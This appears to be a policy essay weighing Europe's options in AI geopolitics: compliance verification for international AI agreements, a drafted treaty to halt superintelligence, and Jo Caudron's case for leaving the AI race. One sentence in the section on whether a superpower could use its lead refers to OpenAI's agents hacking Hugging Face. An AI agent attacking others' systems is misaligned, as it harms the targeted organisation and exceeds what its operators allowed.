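The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to develop technology for checking compliance with international AI agreements. Its Diplomacy scenario and the deal in *AI 2040* both depend on such checks. The Centre argues that neither superpower can credibly verify the other's compliance, because each would suspect the other of cheating, and that Europe could supply the trust they lack. It proposes tools for checking different aspects of a data centre.

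An inspector's computer can work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a message that only that chip can sign and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

**What are they doing?** Hardware in or beside the chips could show whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

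Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. Inspectors could use it to learn, without getting the model's weights, whether a model had failed a test of dangerous skills.

Inspectors can use a tamper-evident log to check whether anyone has changed the records. Each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would also have to alter every later one, and inspectors with an earlier copy of the log would notice.

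None of this would find an undeclared data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for such sites using intelligence agencies, supply chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. It describes remote checks as immature and proposes starting with continuous physical access to the chips for inspectors. Europe could train such inspectors now, but its spy satellites and intelligence services are far less capable than those of the superpowers.

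### Would both superpowers trust Europe?

The Centre compares Europe's potential role to Vienna's as neutral ground for Cold War negotiations. But Austria declared permanent neutrality in 1955, whereas most EU countries are American allies. The Netherlands would be an especially awkward broker, because it is a founding member of NATO and the Dutch company ASML can't sell its best machines to China. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, which is partly meant to protect its members against Chinese pressure. The Centre acknowledges that the plan needs support from both superpowers, and that Europe might seem to take sides if it used the technology more on one than on the other.

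Washington would also have doubts about letting European inspectors into American data centres, because the EU fines American technology companies and hopes to build competing ones. If Europe also tried to become a contender, as it does in the Centre's Multipolar World, both superpowers would have reason to suspect it of spying for its own developers.

Europe could reduce the need for trust by publishing the designs of its monitoring devices and letting American and Chinese engineers take the devices apart and build their own. That would make the devices more acceptable but Europe less important, since the superpowers could then use them without European help. This is hard to reconcile with the Centre's hope that Europe would become indispensable.

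The superpowers may also not need a third party, since each would trust its own inspectors more than anyone else's. Under the INF and START treaties, Washington and Moscow verified each other's missile cuts with their own inspectors and satellites. Scher and colleagues follow this model and leave the United States and China free to check for themselves.

A neutral inspector would be more useful where an inspection could reveal secrets. An American in a Chinese data centre might learn how China trains its models, so Beijing could prefer a Swiss official who reports only whether China has kept the rules. Third parties can also inspect countries other than the US and China, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The Centre suggests EU institutions as hosts. A separate body in Vienna or Geneva, with American and Chinese staff, seems more likely to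 satisfy Beijing.

### What a halt would ask of Europe

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and have drafted a complete treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries that joined would have to:

- declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and admit inspectors;
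- ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk;
- report any run above 10^22 operations in advance, with its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site;
- prohibit research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect;
- help to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the treaty.

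A German university would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly small model. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would reach the reporting threshold in about a week and the banned level in about two years.

The treaty would also end the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in its present form. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of a word). If a model with 400 billion parameters used all of them on every token, 10^24 operations would be enough to train it on about 420 billion tokens, or roughly one per parameter, while developers normally use at least twenty per parameter.

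Existing models would remain available, and Europe would give up less than the United States because it has no lead to lose. A halt would also stop the gap between American and European models from growing, so the terms might be better than they look for a European government that expects to fall further behind. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

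Europe would have very little say in how the treaty worked. The treaty would have an Executive Council to govern it, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council could invite other countries to take part in debates, and might later admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development". Because of ASML, the Netherlands fits that description better than any other European country. ASML may therefore be Europe's best claim to a seat, even though it weakens Europe's claim to be neutral. But the council would decide by consensus and every member would have a veto, which gives the founders a good reason to keep it small.

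### Caudron's case for leaving the race

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to *Europe 2031*, Jo Caudron, who writes and speaks about technology and geopolitics, proposes that Europe stop competing to build the most powerful model and work over the long term towards the most useful adoption of AI. He thinks Europe can't win a race that others defined, and that joining it as a permanent number three, with American chips and models, would only make Europe more dependent.

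Caudron compares frontier models to a Ferrari. Someone improving transport in Paris would have no use for one, because cargo bikes, minibuses and small electric cars work better. Similarly, he says, last year's model can handle most of what companies and governments need, and the average user barely notices the difference. He would use open-weight models for these everyday tasks.

Others share parts of this view. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, consider a European equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos out of reach for now. Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, argues that nobody knows who will capture the value of AI, and that much of it may go to those who put it to work. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also want middle powers to compete in adopting AI, but specifically frontier AI. Their plan therefore still depends on Washington's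 permission, while Caudron's depends on foreign developers, most of them Chinese, continuing to give good models away. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026) more cautiously recommends that Europe put its industrial strengths first but keep investing in the rest of the technology.

Caudron is right that adoption can matter more than quality. Suppose the newest model makes a worker 30 per cent more productive and last year's model makes her 20 per cent more productive. If 60 per cent of a country's workers use the older model, the country's output rises by 12 per cent, while a country where 20 per cent use the newest gains only 6 per cent. But American companies can also adopt widely, and if 60 per cent of American workers used the newest model, the gain would be 18 per cent. China also has a head start in spreading AI. The Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* suggests that Beijing is already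 more interested in this than in reaching superintelligence first.

His plan depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap ones. If the premium stays small, Europe can save a lot of money by using models that are a few months old. If progress is fast and the premium large, Winter-Levy expects Washington to have the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Caudron accepts that the best models are useful when competing against an opponent, and cyber defence is such a case.

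### Could a superpower afford to use its lead?

People who want to stay in the race say that otherwise somebody else will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate the rest. Caudron calls this nonsense because he assumes that no superpower could use AI as a military, geopolitical or economic weapon without bringing down the entire world order.

He may well be right about the most extreme uses. If Washington permanently cut Europe off from every American model, US companies would lose a huge market, US allies would look for other partners, and the US chip industry would have to do without ASML. A government would need an extraordinary reason to accept all that. But a threat works as long as there is some chance that the government making it will carry it out, which is why nuclear powers gain influence from weapons they hardly dare to use.

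Washington has already restricted access to American technology on a smaller scale, most obviously in June 2026, when it blocked foreign users from Anthropic's best models. According to Brookings, the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for Americans too. The measure therefore hurt the United States, as Caudron's premise implies, but Washington imposed it anyway, and the world order survived. In 2025 Washington had also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then later reversed the decision. A superpower can apparently tolerate the harm from limited, easily reversed measures, and repeated short interruptions could do Europe a lot of damage.

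Mutual dependence would also protect Europe less as America's lead grew, because cutting off foreign customers would cost the United States less. Forethought imagines a future in which superintelligence leaves the United States with 99 per cent of world output. The figure is only illustrative, but in that world all foreign customers together would account for 1 per cent of the economy, and America could cut them off at almost no cost.

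Europe could suffer some harm without anyone deciding to attack it. American firms with better AI could take European customers through ordinary competition, and no government ordered OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face. Caudron presents his essay partly as a response to the unrest over such incidents, but Europe can suffer from them whether or not it takes part in the race.

The premise is therefore too strong, though his recommendation doesn't entirely depend on it. Even if a superpower can use AI as a weapon, a cheap fallback might protect Europe nearly as well as the third-best frontier model would.

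### Is a non-aligned Europe weak or strong?

Leaving the race would be easier if both superpowers still wanted Europe's cooperation. Commenters argued about this in July 2026 below Sarah Weiler's reply to Europe 2031. One, pmanen, thinks a non-aligned Europe could be strong because it gets on better with the United States and China than they do with each other, and because AI companies that need steady revenue want its rich single market.

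In pmanen's view, *Europe 2031* makes Europe look weak by treating AI as a race. A race ranks everyone on one scale, so Europe's market, workforce and factories count only if they improve its position. ASML could be Europe's strongest bargaining asset, but in the story it becomes something for Washington to seize. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* offers some support, noting that people within each superpower disagree about what winning would mean.

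EffectiveAdvocate, who defended the story, repeated the group's point that Europe needs leverage first. EffectiveAdvocate also saw no necessary conflict in buying American AI, because Europe's economy could gain from it even though Washington is looking after its own companies. Buying American AI works well for Europe as long as Washington keeps selling it.

The commenters' disagreement depends on how likely the future in *Europe 2031* is. According to pmanen, that future requires that economies without the most advanced model suffer devastating losses, that no competing model is close enough to prevent them, and that AI stops short of a superintelligence that would make everything abundant. It must also be likely enough to justify reshaping Europe's economy and laws.

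If each of the three had a 50 per cent chance and they were independent, the combined probability would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, since rapid progress would make both of the first two more likely. It is also doubtful that the third is required, because Forethought expects superintelligence to enrich the United States and leave middle powers behind by default. Even a one-in-eight chance of economic devastation would justify spending a good deal on insurance.

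Non-alignment works best for a country that can get what it needs elsewhere. After the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union financed much of it. Europe could likewise switch from American AI models to Chinese ones. But China is short of chips itself, and no European government would ask Beijing to replace American troops. A non-aligned Europe would therefore be fairly strong in negotiations over models, but much weaker if Washington brought chips or troops into them.

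Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led AI organisation, according to Brookings. If Washington tolerates this, Europeans have more freedom than the draft letter implies. If Washington makes Kazakhstan choose, a European coalition outside Pax Silica should expect the same demand.
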